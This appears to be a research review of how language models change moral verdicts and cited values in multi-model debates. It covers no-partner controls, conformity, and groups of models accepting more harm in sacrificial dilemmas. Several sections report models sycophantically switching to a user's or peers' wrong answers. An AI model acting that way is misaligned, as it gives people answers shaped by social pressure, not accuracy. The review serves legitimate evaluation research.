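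People or models can reach the same verdict for different reasons, however. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a case where people and language models all rejected someone's excuse for not paying a toll. Most of the people judged the excuse irrelevant to the duty to pay, while the models objected that the car was stolen. In the Reddit debates, too, a similarity of 0.45 means that about two of each model's five values differ from its partner's even after the pair has agreed on a verdict.

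### Reading the same explanation twice

The coder was inconsistent, which limits what readers can learn from these scores. Sachdeva and van Nuenen recoded the explanations in several ways and compared each new set of tags with the original.

| Second coder | Similarity to the original tags |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash again | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomness turned down to zero | 0.64 |
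| GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| A human (100 explanations) | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 |

When two readers tag the same explanation, their tags overlap at about 0.53. When one reader tags the explanations of two models that agree, the tags overlap at 0.42 to 0.48. The agreeing models may have given nearly the same reasons, or the tags may be too rough to distinguish similar reasons from identical ones. These numbers are not enough to tell which.

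The human in the table was one of the paper's two authors, so no independent person checked the coder. A score of 0.53 may be reasonable for this task, though, because people often disagree about values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people reading a short text picked the same main value from a list of ten only 62.4% of the time. In *STONIC* (2026), three annotators judged whether given values were present in a text and reached a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Results depend heavily on the task, however. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two annotators reached 0.75 on much the same question, and the language model they were checking reached about 0.62 against human labels.

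Huang and colleagues report a far better figure for their original labels, which human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the time, but those reviewers were checking labels that a model had already chosen. Accepting "honest communication" as a fair description of a text is much easier than choosing it independently from 48 options.

Random coding errors can't explain why models that agree overlap more, since they would lower similarity whether or not the verdicts matched. But a coder biased by the verdict could explain some of the difference. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the analysis with GPT-5's tags, similarity again rose more in debates that reached consensus, roughly 2.5 to 3 times as much as in deadlocked ones, compared with three to five times with Gemini's original tags. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to Gemini, but GPT-5 read the same verdicts and could share the same bias.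 Giving half credit for related values raised the similarity scores by about 0.02 to 0.04 and left the gap between agreement and disagreement almost as large.

### Values taken up after a change of verdict

To find out which values were persuasive, Sachdeva and van Nuenen counted "inherited" values. A model inherits a value if it changes its verdict and then cites a value that only its partner had cited in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT. GPT most often inherited "Empathy and understanding", and did not inherit any value from Gemini to a statistically significant degree.

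Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these as the most convincing values in the debates. The evidence for that is weak, especially for GPT, which changed its verdict in fewer than 40 debates. Claude and Gemini changed theirs hundreds of times, which is a large enough sample, but several things besides persuasion would produce the same result.

When Claude switched to GPT's verdict, the new verdict usually cleared the writer, and liberty is the usual reason for clearing a writer. GPT also cited liberty so often that its partners had more chances to adopt it than any rarer value. A fairer measure of persuasiveness would divide the number of times a model adopted a value by the number of times its partner cited it.

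The debate rules also required each model to respond to its partner's points after the first round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen wanted the coder to tag only the values a model used to assign fault, but their prompt has no instruction to ignore replies to the partner. The coder could therefore tag a model for autonomy even if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. This may be why similarity rose gradually even in debates that deadlocked.

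Some inherited values may not be new. Claude may have mentioned autonomy in the first round, for example, but the coder may have missed it then and tagged it later. When the coder reads an identical text again, the similarity between the two codings is 0.64, which with five tags each time means that about one tag in five changes. A model can also find a new reason on its own. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% of GPT-4o's answers to disputed exam questions changed when it reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer.

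It would help to know how often models start citing their partner's values without changing their verdict. If Claude starts citing autonomy nearly as often when it keeps blaming the writer as when it changes its verdict, then the value had little effect on the verdict.

### Telling the models to be empathetic

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried changing the values directly by rerunning the synchronous debates with a prompt telling the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. They then measured the share of messages tagged with that value. They appear to have calculated the "% increase" column in their table by dividing each change by the later figure instead of the earlier one, which makes every increase look smaller than it was. The table below gives both versions.

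| Model (and partner) | Original prompt | Empathy prompt | Increase as published | Increase recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (Claude) | 0.262 | 0.492 | 46.7% | 88% |
| GPT (Gemini) | 0.244 | 0.477 | 48.9% | 95% |
| Claude (GPT) | 0.297 | 0.403 | 26.2% | 36% |
| Claude (Gemini) | 0.293 | 0.378 | 22.6% | 29% |
| Gemini (GPT) | 0.311 | 0.433 | 28.2% | 39% |
| Gemini (Claude) | 0.290 | 0.396 | 26.7% | 37% |

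With the new prompt, GPT cited empathy nearly twice as often, going from less often than either partner to more often than both. Because one instruction could reverse this difference between the models, it is hard to call it part of a model's character.

How many rounds the debates took and how often the models revised their verdicts barely changed. These counts don't track which verdict a model chose, so some individual verdicts may have changed. But the result suggests that the values a model cites can change a lot while its behaviour in the debate stays much the same. If so, a rise in value similarity is weak evidence that the models have converged in anything deeper than the language they use.

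*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar pattern outside debate. Nearly all of the 13 models it compared used the language of mature, principled moral reasoning whatever the dilemma, while some chose actions that didn't fit their justifications. Prompts can affect choices too, though perhaps less easily. When Liu et al. (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, put a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt, models' behaviour moved 14% closer to that ranking.

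### Measuring values by choices

Another way to find out what a model values is to make it choose between values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with LitmusValues, a test built on 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each action, using 16 broad classes such as care, privacy and truthfulness. The model under test then picked an action. In one dilemma, an AI that is supposed to grade only the technique of a student's essay notices a coded cry for help. Reporting it puts care above privacy. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

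Every choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Chiu and colleagues turn the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that value A wins against value B is

*P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))*

They happened to test all three models that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used as their main debaters. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to their ratings.

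| Model | Freedom | Care | Chance that freedom beats care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1014 | 1000 | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1053 | 986 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 980 | 1044 | 41% |

In the debates, GPT seemed to favor autonomy, while Claude and Gemini seemed to favor empathy. In their choices here, Claude put freedom furthest ahead of care, and GPT was nearly indifferent between the two. Only Gemini's choices matched the values it seemed to favor in debate. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because freedom and care in a dilemma about AI safety are not quite the same as autonomy and empathy in a family quarrel. But they are a good reason not to infer a model's priorities from the values it often mentions.

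Chiu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked models directly about their values. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked which mattered more, but first when they had to choose an action. The correlation between the rankings the models stated and those implied by their choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

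For studying debates, the main advantage of this method is that each action's value labels are fixed before the model chooses, so they can't change to fit its justification, as the tags in the Reddit debates can. One weakness is that most actions carry several values, so the method can credit one value with a win when the model chose the action because of another. Another is that a language model assigned the labels, though in a check of 150 dilemmas, people mostly agreed that the labelled values supported the actions, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5.

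The dilemmas also concern AI systems that deceive or seek power, unlike the quarrels on Reddit. *Growth First Care Second* (2026) uses more similar material, value conflicts from Reddit's advice forums, and reports that models consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. Dilemmas like these could test whether a debate changes a model's priorities. Two models would choose between actions in one set of dilemmas, debate a different case, and then choose in a new set. If the debate had brought their values closer together, they should agree more often in the second set than in the first.

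## How many changes happen without a debating partner

Gemini changed its first verdict in nearly nine out of ten disputes with GPT, but it might have changed many of those verdicts if someone had asked it again without a debate. Such changes are especially likely in disputes, because two models disagree more often when one of them happens to give an unusual answer.

Suppose a model debates 100 dilemmas with a partner that finds the writer of each one not at fault. The model always clears the writer in 60 of them, and in the other 40 it is equally likely to blame or clear the writer. The two will disagree on about 20 dilemmas. If an experimenter asks the model about those 20 again without mentioning the partner, it will change about 10 verdicts, all to match the partner's. In a debate, those changes would look like persuasion. Asking again about all 100 dilemmas would change only about 20%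 of the verdicts, compared with 50% of the disputed ones, so a model's overall instability can badly understate its instability in disputes.

A no-peer control measures these changes directly. The experimenter asks the model to reconsider the disputed questions without showing it anyone else's answer.

### Reconsidering alone

Hao and colleagues built an experiment around such a control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. They disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 had complete records, leaving 5,200 answers to follow up. The researchers then ran three separate continuations from each answer:

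- **Alone:** the copy saw only its own earlier answer.
- **Answers:** it also saw what the other four copies had answered.
- **Answers and reasoning:** it also saw how they had reached those answers.

All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or consensus. GPT-4o changed 37.0% of its answers when reconsidering alone, 46.9% after seeing the others' answers, and 50.6% after also seeing their reasoning.

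To isolate the effect of peers, Hao and colleagues define strict conformity. A copy conforms in this sense if it keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees what the peers chose. Since 1,923 answers changed alone, 5,200 − 1,923 = 3,277 were stable, and 960 of those switched to a peer's answer:

*strict conformity = 960 / 3,277 = 29.3%*

Some of the 960 are probably still noise, because an answer that stayed the same in one solo attempt might change in a second. If peers had no effect, about as many answers should have changed only with peers as changed only alone. Instead, 1,094 changed only with peers (including 134 that moved to an answer no peer had given) and 581 changed only alone. Chance could therefore account for up to about half of the apparent conformity. It may account for less, since some of the 581 may have stayed the same with peers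 because other copies agreed with them. Running the solo condition twice would give a better estimate.

Because exam questions have an answer key, Hao and colleagues could also check whether each change helped.

| When the answer changed | Total | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
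| Only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. It could not have corrected many of the remaining errors, because in about half of the cases where a stable copy was wrong, none of its peers had the right answer either. The answers that changed only after a copy read its peers' reasoning got slightly worse overall, so the arguments seem to have been persuasive whether or not they were right.

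The exchange made the group no more accurate than reconsidering alone did. A majority vote of the copies' first answers was right on 76.22% of the 4,900 questions. That rose to 77.35% after the copies reconsidered alone, and was also 77.35% after they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the group's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on 107 others, and used 57% more text.

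Models also differed widely in how often they changed their answers alone. On questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so subtracting its solo rate would give a negative estimate of peer influence. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing the peers' answers may have made its own more stable. The models look more alike on stable answers, where strict conformity, calculated from the published counts, was about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% for Qwen3-Plus, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

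### Voting instead of debating

Choi, Zhu and Li had already questioned how much models gain from talking to each other. Their paper *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debate with a plain majority vote on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% correct on its own, 73.8% in the best of nine debate formats, and 76.9% when its copies voted without debating. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4% on the same three measures. The debates also ended in a vote, so most of their advantage over a single model plausibly came from pooling five answers.

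Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. An agent spreads a total weight *A* over the possible answers and picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. When the agent reads *n* answers from peers, it adds one unit of weight to an answer each time a peer gives it. Let *p* be the share of its weight on the right answer. If the peers are also right with probability *p* on average, the expected new share is

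*(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p*

An agent with three of its four units on the right answer will, on average, read three right answers from four peers. It then has six of eight units on the right answer, which is still 75%. In any one debate it might read only one right answer and fall to 50%, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The theory assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so it cannot show that arguments don't matter. Debate also sometimes scores higher than voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate format scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote. In the test closest to a value judgment, the copies had to pick which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Some debate formats beat the vote by a few points, but all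 the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The algebra also applies to verdicts that are neither right nor wrong. If copies of one model only count each other's verdicts on a moral dilemma, debate should leave the average mix of verdicts unchanged. But on dilemmas about harming one person to save several, groups consistently lean further in one direction than the same models do alone, so counting can't fully explain the shift.

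### What carries over to moral questions

Hao and colleagues' method works almost unchanged for moral questions. An experimenter can count strict conformity without knowing which answer is right, because the definition only compares a model's answers under different conditions. The table of corrections and errors, however, has no equivalent for moral questions. An experimenter could record whether a change adds or removes blame, or whether it brings the model closer to most human commenters, but neither measure would show that the verdict had improved.

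The 37% figure doesn't apply to every subject either. Alone, GPT-4o changed 47% of its disputed answers in mathematics, 37% in philosophy and 24% in history. The mathematics rate may be higher because a second attempt at a calculation can go differently. The wording of the request matters too. On a different exam of 198 hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. When it couldn't see its earlier answer, two attempts disagreed 22.4% of the time.

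### Rerunning the Reddit dilemmas

In 2026, Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked their debate experiment by giving each of the three main models all 1,000 dilemmas three more times without a partner. They compared these verdicts with those from the first round of the synchronous debates.

| Model | Solo verdict matched first-round verdict | Cleared the writer, first round | Cleared the writer, alone |
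|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85–87% | 79–85% | 75–77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71–78% | 55–56% | 51–53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53–54% | 51–52% | 26–27% |

Each model gave its first-round verdict before seeing a partner's answer, so a partner's influence cannot explain any of the mismatches. Gemini's verdicts differed in about 46% of dilemmas, more than the 41% in which it changed its verdict when debating GPT. Instability could therefore explain all of Gemini's apparent deference to GPT, though this is not likely.

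The reruns are an imperfect control because they used a different prompt. In the debates, the system prompt told each model that it would deliberate with another agent and allowed it two paragraphs. The solo prompt called the model "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and asked for one paragraph in a format that software could read. Under the solo prompt, Gemini blamed everyone in about a quarter of dilemmas, compared with 6 to 7% in the debates, and cleared the writer half as often. At least a quarter of its verdicts had to change to shift the totals that much. Chance can't explain the shift, since the totals barely varied among the three solo runs, so more than half of Gemini's mismatches must come from the change of prompt.

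Comparing the solo runs with each other would remove the effect of the prompt, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen's tables compare them only with the debates. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by the same two researchers, comes closer to measuring the noise, using posts from the same forum and months. When they repeated an identical prompt, each of four models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4 to 13% of cases. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also nearly constant. Those runs used a lower randomness setting than the debates and included easier posts, so the noise in the debates was probably higher. Changing how they posed the question had a much larger effect. In a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, which overrepresents the rarer ones, a model gave the same verdict under two structured prompts only 67.6% of the time.

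The reruns also covered all 1,000 dilemmas, while a model could revise its verdict only in a dispute. Its verdicts were probably less stable in the disputed dilemmas, as in the example of the 100 dilemmas. But a model in a debate can see its own previous verdict, which seems to make it less likely to change that verdict. GPT's solo verdicts differed from its first-round verdicts in about 14% of dilemmas, but GPT changed its verdict in only 9% of its disputes with Claude and 1% of those with Gemini. The reruns could therefore overstate or understate how many verdicts would have changed without a partner.

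A proper control would start from each disputed first-round verdict and keep the debate prompt, including the model's own earlier answer. The model would then reconsider in three separate versions, one with no input from its partner, one with only the partner's verdict, and one with both the verdict and the explanation. Repeating each version perhaps ten times would show how often the verdict changes by chance. The solo version would have to omit the instruction to respond to the partner's points, so its prompt could not exactly match the others.

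This objection applies much less to the turn-order result. If GPT had only been answering at random again, speaking second would not have raised its agreement with Claude from about 66% of dilemmas to nearly 90%.

### Newer models on opinion questions

Qian studied debates on 50 questions from international opinion surveys, which also have no answer key. The debaters were three GPT-5.6 models and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In two-model debates, a model changed its answer in only 4 to 5% of turns. Influence from the other model and random noise together therefore account for few changes, although the two could partly cancel each other out, as they may have for Qwen3-Plus.

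The low rate doesn't prove that newer models resist persuasion. Qian did not limit the debates to disputed questions, and models given no instruction about tone reported strong agreement with most of what they read. To create more conflict, Qian privately told one debater to oppose whatever message it was answering. Its partner then switched in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued without that instruction.

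Qian also used another kind of control, replacing a partner's argument with neutral filler of about the same length. The model then rated its own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). When both debaters were disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B rated its position 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after a real argument. Inkling's rating fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. Arguments could thus weaken a model's support for its earlier position even when it kept the same option, and a count of changed verdicts would miss that effect.

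Stating an answer affected the model's choice much more than any argument did. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B would choose its eventual option was 46% when it had read only the question and 93% once its own answer was in the context. A control without a debating partner would not detect this effect if it hid the model's earlier answer.

### Conformity and uncertainty

Noise and conformity may have a common cause. When a model is close to undecided, chance or slight pressure from a peer can change its answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models were less likely to follow a majority on questions where they were initially more confident.

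Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty by asking seven models each exam question 50 or 100 times. They called a model certain if it gave the same answer every time. In a new conversation, the model chose an answer, then a simulated user suggested a wrong one. On average, the models switched 10 to 29% of the time when certain and 30 to 40% when uncertain, depending on the subject. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5% of economics questions when certain and 21.9% when uncertain, but on medical diagnosis the gap was only 1.5 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the switches made under certainty to sycophancy, the habit of going along with a user.

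Hao and colleagues found confidence a much weaker predictor of changed answers. GPT-4o gave its first answer an average probability of 89% when the answer never changed and 86% in cases of strict conformity. But they measured confidence after the model had written out its reasoning, when it had largely settled on an answer. Guo and colleagues' repeated sampling can detect uncertainty that this method misses. The number of peers on each side predicted changes far better than confidence did. A stable copy with the right answer switched to a peer's wrong one 68% of the time when no peer shared its answer, and 6% of the time when three did.

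*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement. The researchers tested six models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each gap 100 times. It then chose between candidate words 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the choices of invented participants, who all picked the word the model had chosen less often. Because the researchers compared two sets of 100 answers to the same question, chance could explain only small differences between them.

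When ten invented participants chose a word the model had often written itself, the share of its answers matching theirs rose by an average of 49 percentage points. The share rose by 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its usual choice, and it did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. A single participant choosing a word the model already used raised the share by 22 points. Models may follow others more readily here than on a moral question, because the choice between two suitable words matters very little. Still, these models shifted only towards answers that were already plausible to them.

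*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that rewriting a post about a moral dilemma tended to change a model's verdict more often when the model gave inconsistent verdicts on that dilemma. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. The experiments involved no debating partner, but if a partner's verdict affects a model the way a change of wording does, a debate will mostly change verdicts that were already unstable.

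## Groups of models accept more harm for the greater good than single models

On dilemmas about harming one person to save others, discussion shifts models' average rating, and nearly always toward accepting the harm.

In one such dilemma, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, has no legal way to prevent it, and considers poisoning the patient. Approving of the poisoning because it saves more lives is a utilitarian judgment, which favours the best overall outcome. Rejecting it because killing a patient is wrong is a deontological judgment, which puts a moral norm ahead of the outcome. In another version, the doctor presses a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life. Psychologists call the first version a personal dilemma, because the doctor does the harm directly, and the second an impersonal one.

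People usually find impersonal harm much easier to accept than personal harm. In *Empathy for others' suffering and its mediators in mental health professionals*, more than 80% of participants would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but only about one in seven would push a man in front of it.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of dilemma to GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. All six models rated the harm in personal dilemmas as more acceptable after discussion with copies of themselves than when they answered alone.

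### Six rounds and a private rating

In the solo condition, a model read the dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model took turns discussing the dilemma over six rounds. The prompt set consensus on the rating as their goal and said they could adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a final argument and rating, which the prompt described as private.

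Keshmirian and colleagues compared the two conditions with a regression for ordered ratings. For any point *k* on the scale,

*log-odds of a rating above k = β × group + u − θ(k)*

Here *group* is 1 for a group and 0 for a solo model, *u* accounts for differences between dilemmas, and *θ(k)* is the threshold for passing point *k*. The odds ratio is *e* raised to *β*.

Across all the dilemmas, *β* was 0.31 (an odds ratio of about 1.4), but the effect differed greatly between personal and impersonal dilemmas. For personal dilemmas, *β* was 0.594 (an odds ratio of 1.8) in an early version of the paper and 0.635 (1.9) in a later conference poster by Keshmirian and colleagues. For impersonal dilemmas, the poster's estimate was −0.02, so discussion had no detectable effect.

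The next table gives the poster's estimates for each model. As an illustration, the last column shows the share of dilemmas a model would rate 5 or more after discussion if it rated 20% of them that high when working alone.

| Model | Effect of discussion (β) | Odds ratio | Ratings of 5 or more, if 20% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
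| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three or more. Across all the models, the shift did not depend on group size in this way, and the average effect was slightly larger in pairs (0.74) than in triads (0.55).

Working on their own, all six models gave personal dilemmas an average rating below 4, on the unacceptable side of the scale, from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. An odds ratio of 1.8 would probably leave the average for GPT-4.1 groups below 4 too, so "less opposed to the harm" describes those groups more accurately than "in favour of it".

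The p-values are probably too small. Two copies that have just read the same discussion tend to give similar ratings, but the regression has no term for the discussion and treats their ratings as independent. The main effect in personal dilemmas is about 14 times its standard error, so it would remain significant after a large correction. The effect for GPT-4.1 is only about three times its standard error and might not.

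### Whether one model would have moved alone

In the main solo condition, a model rates the dilemma once, while each member of a group rates it six times before its final answer. Repeatedly reconsidering the dilemma might by itself lead a model to accept more harm, so comparing these conditions doesn't isolate the effect of peers.

To test whether repeated thinking alone could cause the shift, Keshmirian and colleagues added a self-debate, in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. Their poster describes the test but doesn't give the result. Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, an automated summary of the conference paper, reports that self-debate produced no significant shift, but it gives no estimate of the shift's size. If that is right, it is good evidence that repeated thinking is not enough, although a small test could miss a shift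 as large as GPT-4.1's.

Self-debate also changes the task from reaching a consensus to finding faults in the model's own argument, which removes the reason to move toward another rating. A closer control would give one model the same six turns and the same invitation to adjust its opinion, but no partner. Another version could show it a partner's ratings without the arguments.

The poster also compares ratings within groups, which avoids the single-rating problem. Keshmirian and colleagues told both members of some pairs to reason deontologically, then compared their first-round ratings with their joint judgment. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.38 in these pairs and fell by 0.32 in pairs with one deontological and one utilitarian member. The rise in the deontological pairs shows that ratings can increase during a discussion, though some of it may have occurred because the models followed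 the instruction less closely as the conversation grew longer.

### How identical copies move together

Copies of the same model can influence each other in a debate because their opening arguments and ratings differ slightly by chance, and each copy then responds to text it didn't write.

Keshmirian and colleagues print one complete discussion between two copies. An enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, and will take both if the parent refuses to choose. The copies discuss whether choosing is acceptable. Their ratings, in order, were:

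*2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6*

The first copy then gave a 7 in private, and the second gave a 6. If they had averaged their positions, neither could have gone above 3.

The first few turns look more like a ratchet. Each copy takes the other's latest rating as its starting point and adds a little:

*next rating = partner's last rating + d*

If *d* were zero, the second copy would have accepted the rating of 2 and the discussion would have ended. With *d* at 1, the ratings rise by one point per turn, as they did up to 5. A small shared tendency to treat the last rating as slightly too harsh is enough to cause this, even if neither copy is very persuadable.

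Identical copies are especially likely to share such a tendency. An argument that seems strong to one will probably seem strong to the other, and neither has a different outlook that would lead it to object. In the printed discussion, the second copy introduced "moral resilience" in its second turn, meaning roughly that a parent who chooses is preserving some humanity in a terrible situation. Both copies then repeated the idea in nearly every turn without adding much to it, and treated it as a further reason to raise the rating. They also kept repeating that the choice violated fundamental rights, but never lowered a rating because of it.

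This is one transcript, and its four-point jump is far larger than the average effect, but it shows how a group's judgment can end up outside the range of its members' initial judgments. On the poster, pairs of identical models shifted toward accepting harm (0.29), while pairs from different model families shifted away from it (−0.30). Pairs of different sizes have an estimate of 1.40, which by the table's heading should be a large shift toward accepting harm, but Papernotes interprets it as a shift the other way. It would be premature to recommend mixing models as a remedy until someone settles the sign of this estimate.

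Group polarisation, in which a group becomes more extreme in the direction its members already leaned, doesn't fit these results well. Alone, the models leaned against personal harm, so polarisation should have made the groups stricter, but they moved toward the middle of the scale. Perhaps discussion makes models more moderate, since each turn gives them another reason to avoid a low score. That would also explain the null result for impersonal dilemmas if the models, like people, began with milder views of those. But the ratings in the printed discussion climbed well past the middle, so moderation can't be the whole explanation. Plotting each group's final rating against its members' solo ratings would help test this, because a pull toward the middle should lower ratings that started above 4.

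### Impartiality or tolerance of harm

A model could rate the poisoning more acceptable because it weighs the welfare of everyone affected more equally, or because it treats killing as less wrong. Keshmirian and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which comes from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Respondents rate their agreement with general statements, some of which measure impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare deserves equal concern. Others measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good.

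Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people who accepted the sacrifice in sacrificial dilemmas didn't show more impartial concern for others. They were more self-centred and more lenient about clear moral wrongs. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), Kahane argues that these answers lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook and that ordinary moral notions explain them better. By that argument, a model that rates the poisoning higher after debate has given a more utilitarian answer, but not necessarily for utilitarian reasons.

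The early version of the paper reports that, for the six models together, impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups. But its table, labelled as comparing groups with solo models, seems to contradict this.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 (not significant) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (not significant) | 1.43 |
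| Qwen3 | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

If these numbers are group minus solo, as the label suggests, most groups became more tolerant of harm and none became significantly more impartial, so the text is wrong. If they are solo minus group, the text is right about impartiality, but five of the six models became less willing to endorse harm in general even as they accepted more of it in specific dilemmas. The text and the usual interpretation of the harm column can both be right only if the two columns use opposite orders of subtraction.

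The appendices don't resolve this. The title of one chart has an arrow from group to solo, while its caption defines positive values as higher ratings in groups. In the analysis of another questionnaire, the text describes a positive estimate for the pooled models and a negative estimate for QwQ as utilitarian boosts, though both are for the same type of dilemma. A table that separates harm by action from harm by omission also shows signs of a copying error, because Qwen3 and QwQ have identical results for action, down to the standard error.

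In every model, the two estimates have opposite signs, and in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ both are significant. If both columns subtract in the same order, discussion made those three models more utilitarian in only one sense. They became either more impartial and less tolerant of harm, or less impartial and more tolerant of it. The second possibility fits their scores in the dilemmas better, since those dilemmas are about harming someone. Keshmirian and colleagues have released their code, and rerunning this part of the analysis should settle the direction quickly.

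Groups also gave more utilitarian ratings in both kinds of factual dilemma, those about killing one person to save many and those about non-lethal sacrifices or trade-offs of resources. The pooled estimate was 2.12, an odds ratio of about 8, which is much larger than the effect in the personal dilemmas. The shift appeared even where nobody had to die, which fits poorly with the idea that groups only lose their resistance to direct, hands-on harm.

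### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

Someone who refuses to poison the patient may care about the norm against killing, doubt that the benefits are worth it, or dislike intervening in anything. The CNI model, described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, separates these possibilities by estimating sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). To estimate them, it uses versions of each dilemma that vary whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms and whether a norm forbids or requires the action.

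In the model, consequences decide the response with probability *C*. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability *N*, and if neither does, the respondent does nothing with probability *I*. When a norm forbids an action whose benefits outweigh its costs,

*P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)*

When the costs outweigh the benefits, consequences also count against acting, so the first *C* drops out. The following invented example starts with *C* at 0.3 and both *N* and *I* at 0.5.

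| | Acts when benefits outweigh costs | Acts when costs outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| *C* rises to 0.4 | 55% | 15% |
| *N* falls to 0.29 | 55% | 25% |

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma covers only the middle column, where a group that gives more weight to outcomes looks the same as one that no longer gives weight to the norm. They differ in the last column, where the first group avoids pointless harm more often and the second commits more of it. The second is clearly worse for anyone taking advice from a group of models.

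Rokosz, Białek and colleagues applied this method to people in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025). Human groups became more sensitive to consequences, while their sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction stayed about the same. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models differ from this pattern and from one another.

Keshmirian and colleagues' evidence for particular mechanisms is weak. The early version of their paper compares average ratings in the four types of dilemma but doesn't report separate estimates of *C*, *N* and *I*. Across all six models, ratings rose significantly only in dilemmas where acting both produced the best outcome and respected the norm. The researchers interpreted this rise as greater sensitivity to outcomes, but greater respect for norms or less reluctance to act would also have raised the ratings. Nor is the rise a utilitarian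 shift in the usual sense, because a deontologist would recommend the same action.

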